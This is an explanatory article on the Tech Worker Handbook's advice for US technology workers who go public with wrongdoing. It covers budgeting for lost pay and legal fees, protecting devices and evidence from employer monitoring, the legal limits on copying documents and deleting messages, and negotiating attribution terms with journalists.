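# The Tech Worker Handbook on money, security and the press: its advice for workers who go public

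## What is the Tech Worker Handbook, and how does it tell a worker to plan for the cost?

The Tech Worker Handbook is a free website for technology company workers in the United States who are deciding whether to become whistleblowers. Whistleblowers disclose wrongdoing they know of through their work, whether inside the organisation, to an authority or to the public. Much of the advice concerns going public, which means disclosing wrongdoing through the press or publishing it oneself, either named or anonymously. In *Welcome to the Tech Worker Handbook*, its creator, Ifeoma Ozoma, addresses it to every kind of worker, from senior engineers to warehouse handlers and custodians.

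Ozoma had gone public herself. She and a colleague, Aerica Shimizu Banks, left Pinterest's policy team in late May 2020 and accused the company of discrimination and underpayment. Fortune (2020) reported that their statements encouraged Françoise Brougher, Pinterest's second-ranking executive, to come forward too. Pinterest settled with Brougher for $22.5 million, including $2.5 million for nonprofits, according to Time. Ozoma fared far worse, telling Hendrix in *How to Build a Slingshot to Take on Big Tech Goliaths* (2021) that she had lost her job and her health insurance.

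The site launched on 6 October 2021 with funding from the Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investor, as Axios reported in *Tech whistleblower launches site for tech whistleblowers*. It has four guides. The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, wrote the legal guide, which includes the financial advice. Lioness, which helps people bring their stories to the press, wrote the media guide. Matt Mitchell, a security researcher, and Dee Neely of the consulting firm Elite Strategy Global wrote the security guide. The Whistleblowing International Network, an association of support groups, worked with whistleblowers on a collection of their stories.

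Ozoma describes the handbook as "not a how-to, set of instructions, checklist, or call to action". She also warns that the advice varies between guides because their authors' experiences differ. She meant the site to be a living document, but the introduction to the Tech Worker Handbook's *Legal* guide still gives The Signals Network's caseload "as of September 2021", which suggests little revision since the launch. Newer work has gone into successors such as The Signals Network's *Tech Whistleblowing Guides*, which now include editions for the United Kingdom and Ireland, with funding from Luminate and help from local lawyers and, in the UK, the whistleblowing charity Protect.

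### The personal assessment

Planning begins with a questionnaire, which has 51 questions in the PDF edition of the Tech Worker Handbook's *Legal* guide. The Signals Network does not expect a worker to answer yes to all of them. Ozoma told Hendrix that a worker should first decide on goals and then find out whether the household can afford for them to speak out, which means surviving without the salary, paying for health insurance, and paying a lawyer who won't work for a share of the winnings.

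The assessment, reproduced in The Signals Network's *Tech Whistleblowing Essentials*, asks how much the worker has saved and which benefits the worker would have to replace, such as health care, child care and help with education costs. It also asks about problems that savings cannot fix: whether the family is ready for a long public fight, whether the worker would accept never working in the industry again, and what would happen to the worker's immigration status. Immigration status can matter more than the rest, because a worker whose permission to stay in the country depends on the job may lose both. The assessment does not answer that question, so a visa holder needs to see an immigration lawyer before working out the finances.

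For health insurance, the Tech Worker Handbook's *Glossary* lists a partner's plan, government-subsidised insurance and COBRA, the federal scheme that lets a departing worker keep the employer's plan by paying for it.

The assessment then turns to anonymity, where Tom Devine, legal director of the Government Accountability Project, a US whistleblower-support group, warns: "The worst approach you can take is to remain semi-anonymous." Devine gives no reason there, but the surrounding questions supply one. A whistleblower who goes public gives up the salary and access to fresh evidence that an anonymous one may keep, but may gain public support. A worker whom managers suspect, but who has not come forward, can lose the salary and access without gaining that support. Nobody can guarantee anonymity, and one of the assessment's questions is whether the worker is prepared for someone to break it.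 A prudent worker therefore budgets for losing the job even when planning to stay hidden.

### The budget template

The Tech Worker Handbook's *Budget Template* is a spreadsheet for forecasting the costs of speaking out and the funds a worker will have left. The worker enters each cost on its own line as units × months × cost per month. Professional costs, such as lawyers and new devices, go in one group, and personal costs, such as rent and insurance, go in another. The worker then adds savings and any expected take-home pay, and the funds left are that total minus the costs. The plan covers three 12-month periods, the first of which starts when the worker begins to consider speaking out and to incur costs.

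An invented example shows how it works. The prices for the lawyer and the phone come from the template's instructions.

| Cost in year one | Units | Months | Cost per month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 1 | 6 | $3,000 | $18,000 |
| Phone | 1 | 1 | $750 | $750 |
| Health insurance | 1 | 12 | $800 | $9,600 |
| Rent | 1 | 12 | $2,500 | $30,000 |
| Living costs | 1 | 12 | $1,500 | $18,000 |
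| **All costs** | | | | **$76,350** |

Suppose the worker has $40,000 in savings and expects a new job to pay $5,000 a month for the last six months of the year. That makes $70,000, which leaves a shortfall of $6,350. If the job starts three months later, the shortfall is $21,350.

The annual total doesn't show when the money runs out. If the worker buys the phone at once and pays the lawyer for the first six months, costs are $7,800 a month plus the phone. After five months $250 of the savings remains, and by the end of the sixth the worker is $7,550 short, before the first new pay cheque. Anyone using the template should therefore also work out the balance for each month.

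In the second and third years, once the lawyer's bills stop, the new salary exceeds monthly costs by only $200. The worker is still $1,550 short after 36 months, or $16,550 short if the job came late. If the final figure seems too risky, The Signals Network advises workers to think hard about whether to speak out and to consider other routes.

Legal fees are the hardest item in the budget to estimate. One whistleblower told The Signals Network that free legal help had covered everything, while a lawyer reported legal expenses of $192,000 for a single month, which is two and a half times the example budget for a whole year.

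### Paying a lawyer

The Tech Worker Handbook's *Working with Lawyers* page compares three fee arrangements, drawing on a 2011 manual by Devine and Tarek Maassarani. With an hourly fee, the worker pays only for the time the lawyer spends on the case, but the lawyer has a reason to spend more time on it. The page suggests that workers compare bills with estimates, require their written consent for charges above a set maximum, and offer to do minor tasks themselves. At $500 an hour, a rate one whistleblower quoted to researchers, the template's $3,000 a month covers six hours.

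A flat fee, set in advance, suits a defined job such as reviewing a contract. It is a poor fit for a long dispute because nobody can predict the work involved and the lawyer earns nothing for extra effort. The agreement should state exactly what the fee covers.

Under a contingency fee, the lawyer takes a share of any money recovered and otherwise gets no fee. This may be the only arrangement a worker without savings can afford. But the lawyer has little financial reason to continue once an easy settlement falls through, so the contract should include a minimum commitment from the lawyer. *Working with Lawyers* puts the usual share in employment cases at 30–40%, while the glossary gives 33–40%.

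A worker might settle a case for $150,000, with $10,000 of expenses and a 40% contingency fee. If the lawyer deducts expenses first, the fee is 40% of $140,000, or $56,000, and the worker keeps $84,000 before tax. If the lawyer calculates the fee on the full settlement and then deducts expenses, the worker keeps $80,000, which is $4,000 less. The engagement letter should specify which method applies. At $500 an hour, $56,000 would buy 112 hours of a lawyer's time, so a contingency fee can cost more than an hourly one if the case settles quickly. In return, the worker pays no fee if the case is lost.

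A contingency lawyer takes a share of the money a worker recovers, so a worker who wants an unsafe product withdrawn, and has no claim for damages or a reward, must pay another way or find free help. Ozoma advises workers to prepare a pitch. According to The Signals Network, this means checking that the firm regularly takes such cases, saying what remedy they want, and bringing a short written summary of the misconduct, the steps already taken and the evidence. The network also advises them to answer questions honestly, including those about unhelpful facts.

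### How long the money has to last

The forecast depends most on how long the worker goes without pay, and research disagrees on this. The best-known figure comes from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009), a study of 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. The study used news coverage to identify who first brought each case to light, and found that employees had done so in 27. Among the employees whose names became known, 82% were fired, quit under duress or had their duties significantly altered. Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos point out in *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (2021) that this percentage is based on only 17 people.

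The highest estimates of cost come from *Post-disclosure Survival Strategies*, for which Kenny, Fotaki and Bushnell surveyed 92 whistleblowers and interviewed 58 between 2017 and 2018. In the survey, 63% said they had been dismissed and 28% said they had resigned. Respondents reported average total losses and expenses of $284,585. Those who spent time out of work were unemployed for an average of three and a half years, and the average across all respondents was about two years. Of the 40 who gave their legal costs, 17 had spent no more than about $13,000, but ten had spent more than $130,000.

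For these figures, the researchers recruited only whistleblowers who had left their roles because of a disclosure, found many of them through advocacy groups, and heard from more public servants than private employees. The 63% is therefore not the chance that a whistleblower will lose their job. A few very large losses also raise the average cost, since only 39 of the 92 reported more than about $132,000. Kenny and colleagues think their figures may be too low, because people in touch with support groups probably fare better than those without.

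Dey and colleagues reached a milder conclusion from a much larger group. They compared up to 1,168 employees who had sued under the False Claims Act, a US law that rewards people who expose fraud against the government, with colleagues of the same sex and similar age and position. The whistleblowers' incomes were 7.3–8.6% lower, or $5,500–$6,500 a year, over the following decade. Among 89 whose careers the researchers could trace on a networking site, the average wait for a new job was about a year, and 52% moved to a job at least as good.

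A tech worker has two reasons to be cautious about this reassurance. The researchers used the median income of each person's neighbourhood instead of actual pay, and that figure barely changes when someone loses a salary but stays in the same house. Much of their optimism also depends on an expected reward of about $140,000, which the law offers only for reporting fraud against the government. A worker who tells a newspaper about discrimination or a dangerous product cannot expect such a payment.

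A year without pay is a more defensible starting assumption for a budget than six months. It raises the first-year shortfall in the example from $6,350 to $36,350. If the worker is out of work for two years, the average that Kenny and colleagues found, the total shortfall reaches $93,950 even with no further legal bills. The template also has no line for time, though about 40% of those who answered had spent more than 1,000 hours on their disclosure, roughly half a working year.

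### Severance, shares and the price of silence

The template also has no line for forfeited severance or shares, which for many tech workers is the most serious omission. Severance is money an employer pays a departing worker. In return, the worker often has to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that bars them from revealing certain information, or promise not to criticise the company. Sophie Zhang, a former Facebook data scientist, refused a $64,000 severance package with this kind of condition, about ten times the shortfall in the example.

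Shares can be worth far more. In 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher leaving OpenAI, risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity (shares already earned) by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. OpenAI backed down after press coverage, as Sayidali, Ganz and Koch recount in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026), but the law had offered Kokotajlo little protection. If a worker in the same position had counted those shares as savings, their budget would have looked comfortable but depended entirely on the employer's goodwill.

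Accepting severance pay also carries risk. Sarah Wynn-Williams accepted a large severance payment from Meta and later published a critical book about the company. Meta says an arbitrator ruled that the book broke the severance agreement. Fortune (2026) reported that she has asked a court to void the agreement, and that her lawsuit describes an emergency order barring her from criticising Meta or promoting the book.

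Some of this has changed since the Handbook appeared. Ozoma told ABC 17 News that when she left Pinterest, California law gave some protection to workers who broke an NDA to discuss sex discrimination, but none to those who discussed race discrimination. The Silenced No More Act, which Ozoma co-sponsored and the governor signed in October 2021, extended protection to workers who discuss any workplace discrimination or harassment. It does not protect workers who raise concerns about product safety. OpenAI has since cancelled its non-disparagement terms. In November 2026, Breese's *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* reported that Google had reversed its position on gagging former staff, and that Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer, had helped force the change.

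Both companies gave in to pressure, and a company can reverse a policy more easily than a legislature can repeal a law. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to strengthen its proposals for protecting AI whistleblowers. In October, twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI to protect whistleblowers and pressed it about safety researchers it had fired, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026).

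A worker can fix the template by adding one line for severance that speaking out would forfeit and another for shares the employer could cancel or block from sale. Neither should count as savings until a lawyer has read the agreements. *Working with Lawyers* points out that talking to a lawyer does not breach an NDA.

### Financial help in 2026

Outside money for whistleblowers is easier to find than in 2021, at least for those in AI. AIWI, a group that supports AI insiders, compares LASST, Psst.org and The Signals Network in *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*. All three offer grants and free legal advice, and choose their cases at their own discretion.

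They differ in what they pay for. LASST's fund is for AI safety cases with US legal costs and doesn't require whistleblowers to prove financial hardship, according to AIWI's *LASST* page. The fund pays for lawyers, court fees and technical consultants but not for rent, therapy or security. Psst.org, which serves tech and AI workers, can also help with living expenses, mental health care and a career change, but gives only limited help with outside lawyers. The Signals Network covers the widest range of costs and industries, but it does not pay long-term living expenses and may consider an applicant's assets. Someone with a discrimination case like Ozoma's would have to seek help from Psst.org or The Signals Network.

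In the worked example, a grant for the whole $18,000 legal bill would turn the $6,350 shortfall into a surplus of $11,650. It might not solve the cash problem in month six, because LASST prefers to pay after the client has incurred the expense. The $18,000 is also below AIWI's estimate of $20,000 to $200,000 for legal fees in retaliation cases, where an employer has punished a worker for speaking out.

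It is also unclear whether LASST's fund is still open. AIWI's comparison dates from November 2025. The Civic Tech Field Guide's directory entry, *AI Safety Whistleblower Legal Defense Fund*, last changed in April 2026, lists the fund as inactive. A worker should ask LASST directly and leave any grant out of the budget until a fund has agreed in writing to pay it.

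## How should a worker protect devices, messages and evidence?

A lawyer will want proof before taking a case, and most of a tech worker's proof is on systems that the employer owns and can search. The handbook's security guide starts from that problem, and Mitchell writes in *Security* that "all companies track workers."

### What an employer can see

Work laptops log the USB drives plugged into them, and printers record who printed which document and when, according to the Tech Worker Handbook's *When It's Time to Take a Stand*. Employers store email and can search it for keywords, and their security software may note the size and time of file transfers. In the Handbook's *Before You Need It*, Mitchell adds that employers can install software that records keystrokes, takes screenshots or picks up sound in the room. They can also hide watermarks in a video call to identify whoever leaks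 a recording. Office wi-fi logs show which devices connected, when, and how much data they used.

Later evidence mostly supports Mitchell, though nobody can show that every company does this. In *Your boss’s monitoring app didn’t just watch you*, Bussewitz (2026) describes how university researchers signed up as an employer with nine common monitoring apps and then logged in as a worker. All nine apps sent names, email addresses or other identifying data to outside companies. A third of them could track a worker's precise location even outside working hours.

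In 2026 Meta went further by installing software on US employees' computers to capture keystrokes, clicks and occasional images of their screens to train AI agents, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Meta promised not to use the data in performance reviews, but its technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, told staff they could not opt out on a work laptop and warned them that the tool could record their use of Gmail. In June, Washenko's *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (2026) reported that Meta had paused the scheme after exposing sensitive data to the whole company. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) also cites staff protests. A worker who had opened a lawyer's email on one of those laptops might have exposed it even if nobody was investigating them.

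Mitchell suggests asking colleagues in legal, HR or IT what monitoring the company uses, but warns that asking could make the worker a suspect if something leaks later. Starting with the employment agreement is safer. Bussewitz notes that New York, Connecticut, Delaware and Maine require employers to tell workers about monitoring, so workers there should look for that notice before asking anyone.

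### Keeping work and personal life apart

Mitchell advises workers to keep personal files off work devices, and work files off personal ones, from their first day in a job. He advises against reading work email on a personal phone, because signing in may give the employer some control over the device. He also suggests turning down employer-discounted phone plans and fitness trackers, and keeping personal devices off the office wi-fi, including the guest network.

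Taking precautions early matters because a sudden change in a worker's habits can trigger closer monitoring. For example, a worker who has never connected a personal phone to the office wi-fi won't need to change that habit when trouble starts.

Employers sometimes tell workers to install work software on their personal computers. In 2025 xAI told the staff who train its chatbot to install Hubstaff, one of the nine apps in the university test, even if they had only a personal computer. According to The Daily Beast, the company later let them wait for a work laptop. Workers in that position should ask for a work laptop.

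A worker who uses an encrypted app such as Signal still needs a device that the employer doesn't monitor. End-to-end encryption lets only the sender and recipient read a message, not the company carrying it, but monitoring software that takes screenshots can capture the message after the app has decrypted it.

### Collecting evidence

The Tech Worker Handbook's contributors agree that workers should keep detailed records and leave as few traces as possible on company systems. In *Documenting Evidence*, The Signals Network recommends taking notes at the time of events and including the dates of the misconduct, any internal complaint and any retaliation. Mary Inman, a whistleblower lawyer, says in the same piece that notes a worker takes at a lawyer's direction are arguably protected, while notes taken as part of the job probably are not. Workers therefore have good reason to see a lawyer before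 they start taking notes.

Mitchell tells workers to keep work documents off personal phones, but also to photograph incriminating evidence with one. Taking such photos is an exception to the everyday rule, for someone who has decided to gather proof and wants to avoid the company's logs. It is risky because the photo may carry location data and the phone itself may become evidence in a lawsuit. The Signals Network prefers a small tablet with its wi-fi turned off.

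*The AI insider's OpSec & Privacy Toolkit*, from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), also gives two instructions that seem to conflict. It recommends photographing documents with a "personal, non-work phone", but warns against handling highly sensitive evidence on any device tied to the worker's identity. A worker can follow both by keeping a separate device for this evidence alone, and AIWI offers devices to people who need them.

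A worker who photographs a document can still be identified, whichever camera they use. The employer may have marked each copy differently, and the photo will show the mark. The facts alone can also point to the few people who knew them.

The Signals Network quotes the lawyer Stephen Kohn's advice that workers list, while still employed, the records a court or agency should later demand. Workers then have less to copy, and the company supplies the originals.

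### What a hash proves

A hash is a short code that a program computes from a file. Changing a single comma in the file produces a different code. Mitchell suggests making a hash of each piece of evidence and posting the hash publicly or emailing it to a friend.

Suppose a worker photographs a memo on 3 March, posts the photo's hash (a code that a program computes from the file) that day, and releases the photo in September. Anyone can run the released photo through the same program. If the codes match, this exact file existed by 3 March and nobody has edited it since.

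The match doesn't show that the memo is genuine, because a worker who forged it on 2 March could have posted its hash in the same way. Mitchell therefore goes too far in writing that the method verifies a file's authenticity. Proof that the memo is genuine has to come from elsewhere, such as the company's own copy or a colleague who received it.

Removing location data from a photo changes its hash, so the worker should keep the untouched original and hash both versions. An exact copy of a company file has the same hash as the company's own copy, so an employer who sees the hash could search its systems for a match. Photographing the file's contents avoids this because only the worker has that image file.

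The handbook's sample code also needs replacing. It is the hash of the word "hello" made with a method called SHA-1, and attackers can now create two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An employer's lawyer could suggest that the worker prepared two versions of a memo with the same hash, posted that hash and later chose which version to reveal.

The US standards agency, NIST, plans to phase out SHA-1 by the end of 2030 and recommends SHA-2 or SHA-3. NIST (2022) notes that it told federal agencies in 2015 to stop using SHA-1 for time stamps, which are essentially what Mitchell's method creates. Workers should use SHA-256, a form of SHA-2 that produces a 64-character code.

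### What the law lets a worker take

US law gives whistleblowers no general right to copy company documents. Courts weigh the circumstances, and The Signals Network lists six questions from Kohn's work:

- How did the worker get the documents?
- Who did the worker show them to?
- How confidential were they?
- Why did the worker take and produce them?
- What was the employer's confidentiality policy?
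- Could the worker have got them without breaking it?

An engineer who keeps a safety report from their own project and gives it to a government investigator is in a fairly strong position, while one who searches other teams' folders and sends the results to a newspaper is in a weak one. Inman advises workers to take only what is relevant, with "a scalpel, not a hatchet". One of her clients got into trouble for downloading an entire database, and another faced criminal charges for stealing a boss's password.

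The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a lawyer or government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity does not cover giving the same file to a journalist. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people do not break the main federal hacking law merely by misusing information they were entitled to access. Their employer may still fire or sue them.

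Workers should keep personal notes outside company accounts from the start, because retrieving them later can get a worker fired. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote a script to retrieve her own notes about alleged discrimination from her work email. The script set off a security alert, and a month later Google fired her, accusing her of taking confidential documents. Workers should also leave trade secrets and legal advice out of their notes.

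### Delete or preserve?

Some of the handbook's advice on deletion could lose a worker's case. In *Digital Security*, part of the media guide, Lioness tells whistleblowers who have shared sensitive information online to "promptly eliminate any evidence of the communication", including related documents and their search history. Inman says the opposite in the legal guide: "Don't delete any evidence", even if it looks bad. Mitchell agrees with Inman, calling documentation "key" and telling workers to learn how to export their messages.

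Inman and Mitchell are right once a lawsuit is expected. In a case summarised by the law firm Sidley, a federal judge said that parties must preserve information when they know, or should know, that it may be relevant to future litigation. The duty can begin long before anyone files a claim. In *Fast v. GoDaddy*, an employee was still at the company when she and a colleague began gathering her Slack messages for a possible lawsuit. The judge later penalised her for losing and withholding evidence, according to eDiscovery Today (2022). The sanctions included an adverse inference, which lets a jury assume that the missing material would have hurt her case.

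The clearest warning is *Pable v. Chicago Transit Authority*, in which a worker said his employer had forced him out for whistleblowing. He had discussed the events with a colleague on Signal, but the messages were gone when the employer asked for them. According to Yeary (2025), he first said they had vanished from his phone when the colleague deleted them. Signal's chief executive swore that this was impossible, and Pable changed his explanation. He had also switched on a setting that erased messages after 24 hours.

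In *Pable v. Chicago Transit Authority et al* (2023), a magistrate judge at the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois found that Pable had intentionally deleted messages and lied about it under oath. The court dismissed his case. The appeal court upheld the dismissal in 2025, noting that Pable had already been discussing his termination with a lawyer when he triggered the deletion. He and his lawyer also had to split a bill of about $75,000.

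Pable's lies made matters worse, so an honest worker who lost a few messages would probably fare better. Courts reserve dismissal for people who destroy evidence on purpose. Still, a worker who plans to go public and has consulted a lawyer about retaliation can hardly claim that a lawsuit was unforeseeable. That worker should turn off disappearing messages in any relevant chat, stop automatic deletion and ask the lawyer how to store copies.

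Deleting files or messages is an unreliable way to keep them secret. Lioness concedes that a forensic examination may recover deleted files, and Platformer noted in 2026 that Apple had fixed a bug that let police extract deleted and disappearing messages from iPhones.

### Recording conversations

Federal law and most states let people record a conversation they are part of without telling the others. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Working with the Press* lists 15 states that always or sometimes require everyone's consent. In the West they are Washington, Oregon, California, Nevada and Montana; in the Midwest, Michigan and Illinois; and in the East, Vermont, New Hampshire, Massachusetts, Connecticut, Pennsylvania, Delaware, Maryland and Florida.

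The list is useful as a warning, but it doesn't state the law accurately. It leaves out Hawaii, although the Tech Worker Handbook's *Documentation* explains that Hawaii requires everyone's consent if the recorder is installed in a private place. In Oregon, one person's consent is enough to record a phone call, but people speaking face to face must generally know they are being recorded. In Michigan, a state appeals court ruled decades ago that participants may record their own conversations.

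California and Washington, where many large tech companies have their headquarters, are on the list. A video call may also connect people in several states, and courts differ on which state's law applies. For a worker without legal advice, the cautious course is to follow the strictest rule that covers anyone on the call, or to write detailed notes right after the call.

### Which channels still work?

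The handbook's main recommendations are still fairly sound. Signal, Proton Mail and Tor, a network that hides a user's internet address, are all still in AIWI's toolkit. Tutanota, another encrypted email service, is now called Tuta, and Tresorit still offers its file-sending tool free. The clear exception is Wickr, which Mitchell recommended in 2021. Amazon closed the free version at the end of 2023, according to 404 Media's *Wickr Is Dead*.

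In the Tech Worker Handbook's *When Speaking with Reporters*, Mitchell calls Signal the "gold standard of encryption" but worries that a user will struggle to deny a conversation unless the account has a clean phone number. Signal has since introduced usernames, which let a worker contact a reporter without revealing a phone number. The app also hides the number by default from anyone who hasn't already saved it.

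A Signal username only partly hides a worker's phone number. Signal's *Phone Number Privacy and Usernames Deeper Dive* explains that people still need a number to register, and that anyone who knows it can find the account unless the user changes a setting. If someone gives Signal a current username, the company can link it to an account. The Intercept (2024) therefore warned that usernames alone do not protect a phone number from a subpoena. Changing or deleting the username after making contact helps, because Signal soon becomes unable to link the old one to the account. None of this protects a worker if someone hostile gets access to the reporter's phone.

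Email needs more care than parts of the handbook suggest. Proton Mail does not automatically end-to-end encrypt messages to people who use other services, although Lioness writes that these messages are end-to-end encrypted. AIWI tells users to choose the password-protected option for such recipients. A worker who sends an ordinary Proton message to a reporter's Gmail account leaves a copy that Google can read. Mitchell prefers to avoid email altogether.

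Lioness recommends sending documents through SecureDrop, a system for submitting files to a news organisation. It also suggests posting them from a public mailbox with no return address, although the US Postal Service keeps records of mail for law enforcement.

AIWI is stricter than the handbook about devices. It rules out any personal phone or laptop that the worker has used for work or brought onto the employer's premises, which would exclude most people's everyday phone. It first asks workers what they need to protect, who might threaten it and how, which helps them decide whether such precautions are worth the trouble. AIWI also tells insiders to treat accounts as disposable, but a worker who expects a lawsuit should save the messages in an account before abandoning it.

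## How should a worker approach journalists and keep control of the story?

Once the evidence is safe, the worker has to decide who will tell the story. In the Tech Worker Handbook's media guide, Lioness describes three ways the story can come out: the worker takes it to a chosen journalist, publishes it without one, or responds to a journalist who makes contact first.

### Three routes to the public

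According to Lioness, going to a chosen journalist is the most common route. The worker can look for someone who will report accurately and reach the right audience. The outlet checks the facts, which makes the account more credible, but this can take months, and somebody else writes the story.

An event can bring press coverage sooner. In March 2020 Chris Smalls wanted better protection against Covid-19 at the Amazon warehouse in New York where he worked. He told reporters about a walkout before he had organised one, because he thought they would not come for anything less drastic. "I actually worked in reverse," he said. Reporters could not cover the walkout until it happened, so he largely controlled the timing. He also gave up any chance of anonymity, and Amazon fired him on the day of the walkout, saying he had broken quarantine.

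Workers who publish their own accounts choose every word and can include material that an outlet would turn down, but they have less control over who reads them. Chelsey Glasson posted an anonymous memo about pregnancy discrimination on an internal Google message board, and it soon reached Vice. Sophie Zhang wrote a 7,800-word farewell memo for her Facebook colleagues on her last day in September 2020. It reached BuzzFeed News and went viral on Reddit, according to the Tech Worker Handbook's *Reasons to Whistleblow*. Zhang turned down interviews for months and first spoke on the record to the Guardian in April 2021.

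For about seven months, the public knew Zhang's claims mainly from a document she had written for colleagues. Anyone posting an internal memo should write it as if a newspaper will print it and leave out details that could harm co-workers.

When workers self-publish, nobody else checks the facts first. Ariella Steinhorn, who founded Lioness, says outside reporting "lends so much credibility" to a whistleblower, while a string of tweets can seem emotional. Her company connects sources with reporters, so she has an interest in that view, but readers have more reason to trust a claim that someone else has checked. Self-publishing also carries a risk of defamation, which means damaging someone's reputation with a false statement. The Tech Worker Handbook's *Glossary of Whistleblower Terminology* suggests avoiding this by marking opinions with phrases such as "I think", but those words do not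 protect a false factual claim. The Supreme Court ruled in *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990) that a speaker can still be liable for an "opinion" that implies false facts.

Workers have the least time to prepare when a journalist contacts them first. They can decline to talk, and Lioness advises them to research the journalist before agreeing to anything. They should also call back on the newsroom's published number, in case the caller is not a journalist.

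### Finding and contacting a reporter

As an example of the first route, suppose an engineer named Dana Reyes learns that the emergency stop on her company's home robot failed in 11 of 40 tests before the robot went on sale. She wants to warn buyers without giving her name.

Lioness tells workers to start with the audience they want to reach. A consumer reporter at a national outlet would suit Dana better than a trade site for investors. In the Tech Worker Handbook's legal guide, The Signals Network suggests reading a reporter's past stories to judge how fair the reporter is and how loyal to the industry. In the handbook's security guide, Mitchell suggests asking what happened to the sources in similar stories, which is probably the most useful question.

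The Tech Worker Handbook's *Making Contact With a Journalist* recommends sending the first message from a new email address that reveals neither the worker's name nor the employer. The message should be short and ask for a conversation. Some of Lioness's sample subject lines name the company and even the team, which is unwise because Proton Mail does not end-to-end encrypt subject lines. Dana could use the subject line "Product safety tip" and write, "I have test results for a popular home product. Could we talk on Signal this week?"

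Lioness's model message also offers the journalist an exclusive. Dana should hold that offer back until she negotiates, because it is one of the few things she can trade.

Lioness then advises waiting at least a week before following up, and approaching other reporters one by one if the first declines. If four reporters in a row don't reply, a month will pass with the robot still on sale. When people could get hurt during the wait, a worker should immediately tell a regulator or contact several reporters at once without promising any of them an exclusive.

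### What each term lets a reporter print

Before Dana describes the tests, she and the reporter need to agree how the reporter may use what she says. The Handbook's authors define the usual terms as follows:

- **On the record:** the reporter may publish the information and attribute it to the source by name. Reporters assume this applies unless they have agreed otherwise.
- **On background:** the reporter may use the information but may not attribute it to the source.
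- **Deep background:** the reporter may not publish the information and may use it only to understand the issue.
- **Off the record:** The Signals Network warns that some people take this to mean "not for publication" and others "not for attribution". Lioness's glossary gives only the first meaning.
- **Embargo:** the reporter agrees not to publish before a set date and time.
- **Exclusive:** the source gives the information or interview to one outlet only.

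Newsrooms have their own definitions, and the difference over "deep background" is dangerous for workers. The Associated Press' *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024), the rules of a large US news agency, allows a reporter to publish information given on deep background as long as the story doesn't attribute it to anyone. A worker who relied on the Handbook's definition would expect that information to stay out of print.

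The table shows what could appear if Dana says, "The emergency stop failed in 11 of 40 tests."

| Term | As defined in the Tech Worker Handbook | As defined by the Associated Press |
|---|---|---|
| On the record | "The emergency stop failed in 11 of 40 tests," said Dana Reyes, an engineer at the company. | The same |
| On background | The emergency stop failed in 11 of 40 tests, according to a person familiar with them. | The same fact, with whatever description Dana has agreed, such as "an engineer at the company" |
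| Deep background | Nothing | The emergency stop failed in 11 of 40 tests. |
| Off the record | Nothing, or the fact without her name, depending on the reporter | Nothing from Dana, but the reporter may get the same fact from someone else |

An embargo limits only when information can be published, and an exclusive limits only where. The reporter must agree to either one before the worker shares the information. Writing "embargoed" at the top of an email does not bind a reporter who hasn't agreed. An exclusive should also have an end date, because an outlet that loses interest could otherwise leave the worker waiting indefinitely.

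The safest solution is to avoid the jargon. The Ethics and Journalism Initiative's *Best Practices* tells reporters to describe the deal in plain words because even experienced journalists disagree about the terms. Dana's agreement could read: "You may publish the test results and attribute them to 'a person who has seen them'. You will not publish my name, job or team anywhere in the story, or reveal them to the company." The words "anywhere in the story" matter because the same guidance advises reporters to keep the right to name a source elsewhere in an article.

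### The interview and the wait

Lioness recommends getting the terms confirmed in writing and asking what the reporter wants to cover. Reporters often won't share exact questions but will usually outline the topics. In the Tech Worker Handbook's interview advice, Lioness also tells workers to agree on whether either side will record the call, keep their account consistent, and say only what they know. Brittany Kaiser, who exposed the data firm Cambridge Analytica, regretted being so open with reporters, saying, "I acted more like I was in a confessional."

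Lioness says a source can change terms during the interview by announcing, "I want to go off the record," but relying on the announcement alone could go wrong. The Signals Network more cautiously tells workers to make the reporter repeat and acknowledge each instruction. Dana should wait for the reporter to say yes before continuing, and should not expect to take back what she has already said.

After the interview, the reporter talks to other people and may come back to Dana several times. The Associated Press normally requires more than one source when a source is anonymous. It also doesn't let interview subjects approve the text, so she can't insist on reading the draft. She can still ask the reporter to check technical facts and her own words with her. The Government Accountability Project's *Working with Whistleblowers* (2017) encourages journalists to have sources confirm the record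 of their interview.

The most dangerous moment before publication is usually when the reporter asks the company for comment, which a responsible outlet has to do. The company may not have known until then that anyone had talked. It now learns roughly what the reporter has, and it can search access logs, question staff and prepare its own version. The Signals Network advises workers to ask when the questions will go out, generally near the end of the reporting, and to get a warning when they do. By that day Dana should have seen a lawyer and finished gathering evidence. She should also know how long the company has to reply, because it can use that time to look for her.

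### How an unnamed source can still be recognised

A reporter's questions to the company can give a source away. If only three people know that 11 of 40 tests failed, a reporter who asks about that figure narrows the company's search to those three. The Government Accountability Project warns that information only one person had can identify them as surely as a name. Dana could ask the reporter to write "more than a quarter of tests" and to be equally general when raising the subject with the company.

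Newsrooms have good reasons to describe a source in more detail than the source would like. The Associated Press doesn't allow attribution to just "a source", and requires the story to explain why the person wanted anonymity. "An engineer who worked on the emergency stop and fears losing her job" would help readers judge the claim, but it might also let Dana's manager identify her. She should agree with the reporter on the exact description, including the reason for anonymity, before the interview. Mitchell also suggests a short list of personal details that the reporter may not publish without written permission, such as age, home town and children's names.

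Naming colleagues to the reporter carries a similar risk, because one of them may guess who suggested the call. But interviews with many employees can also help, because they give the company more possible sources to consider.

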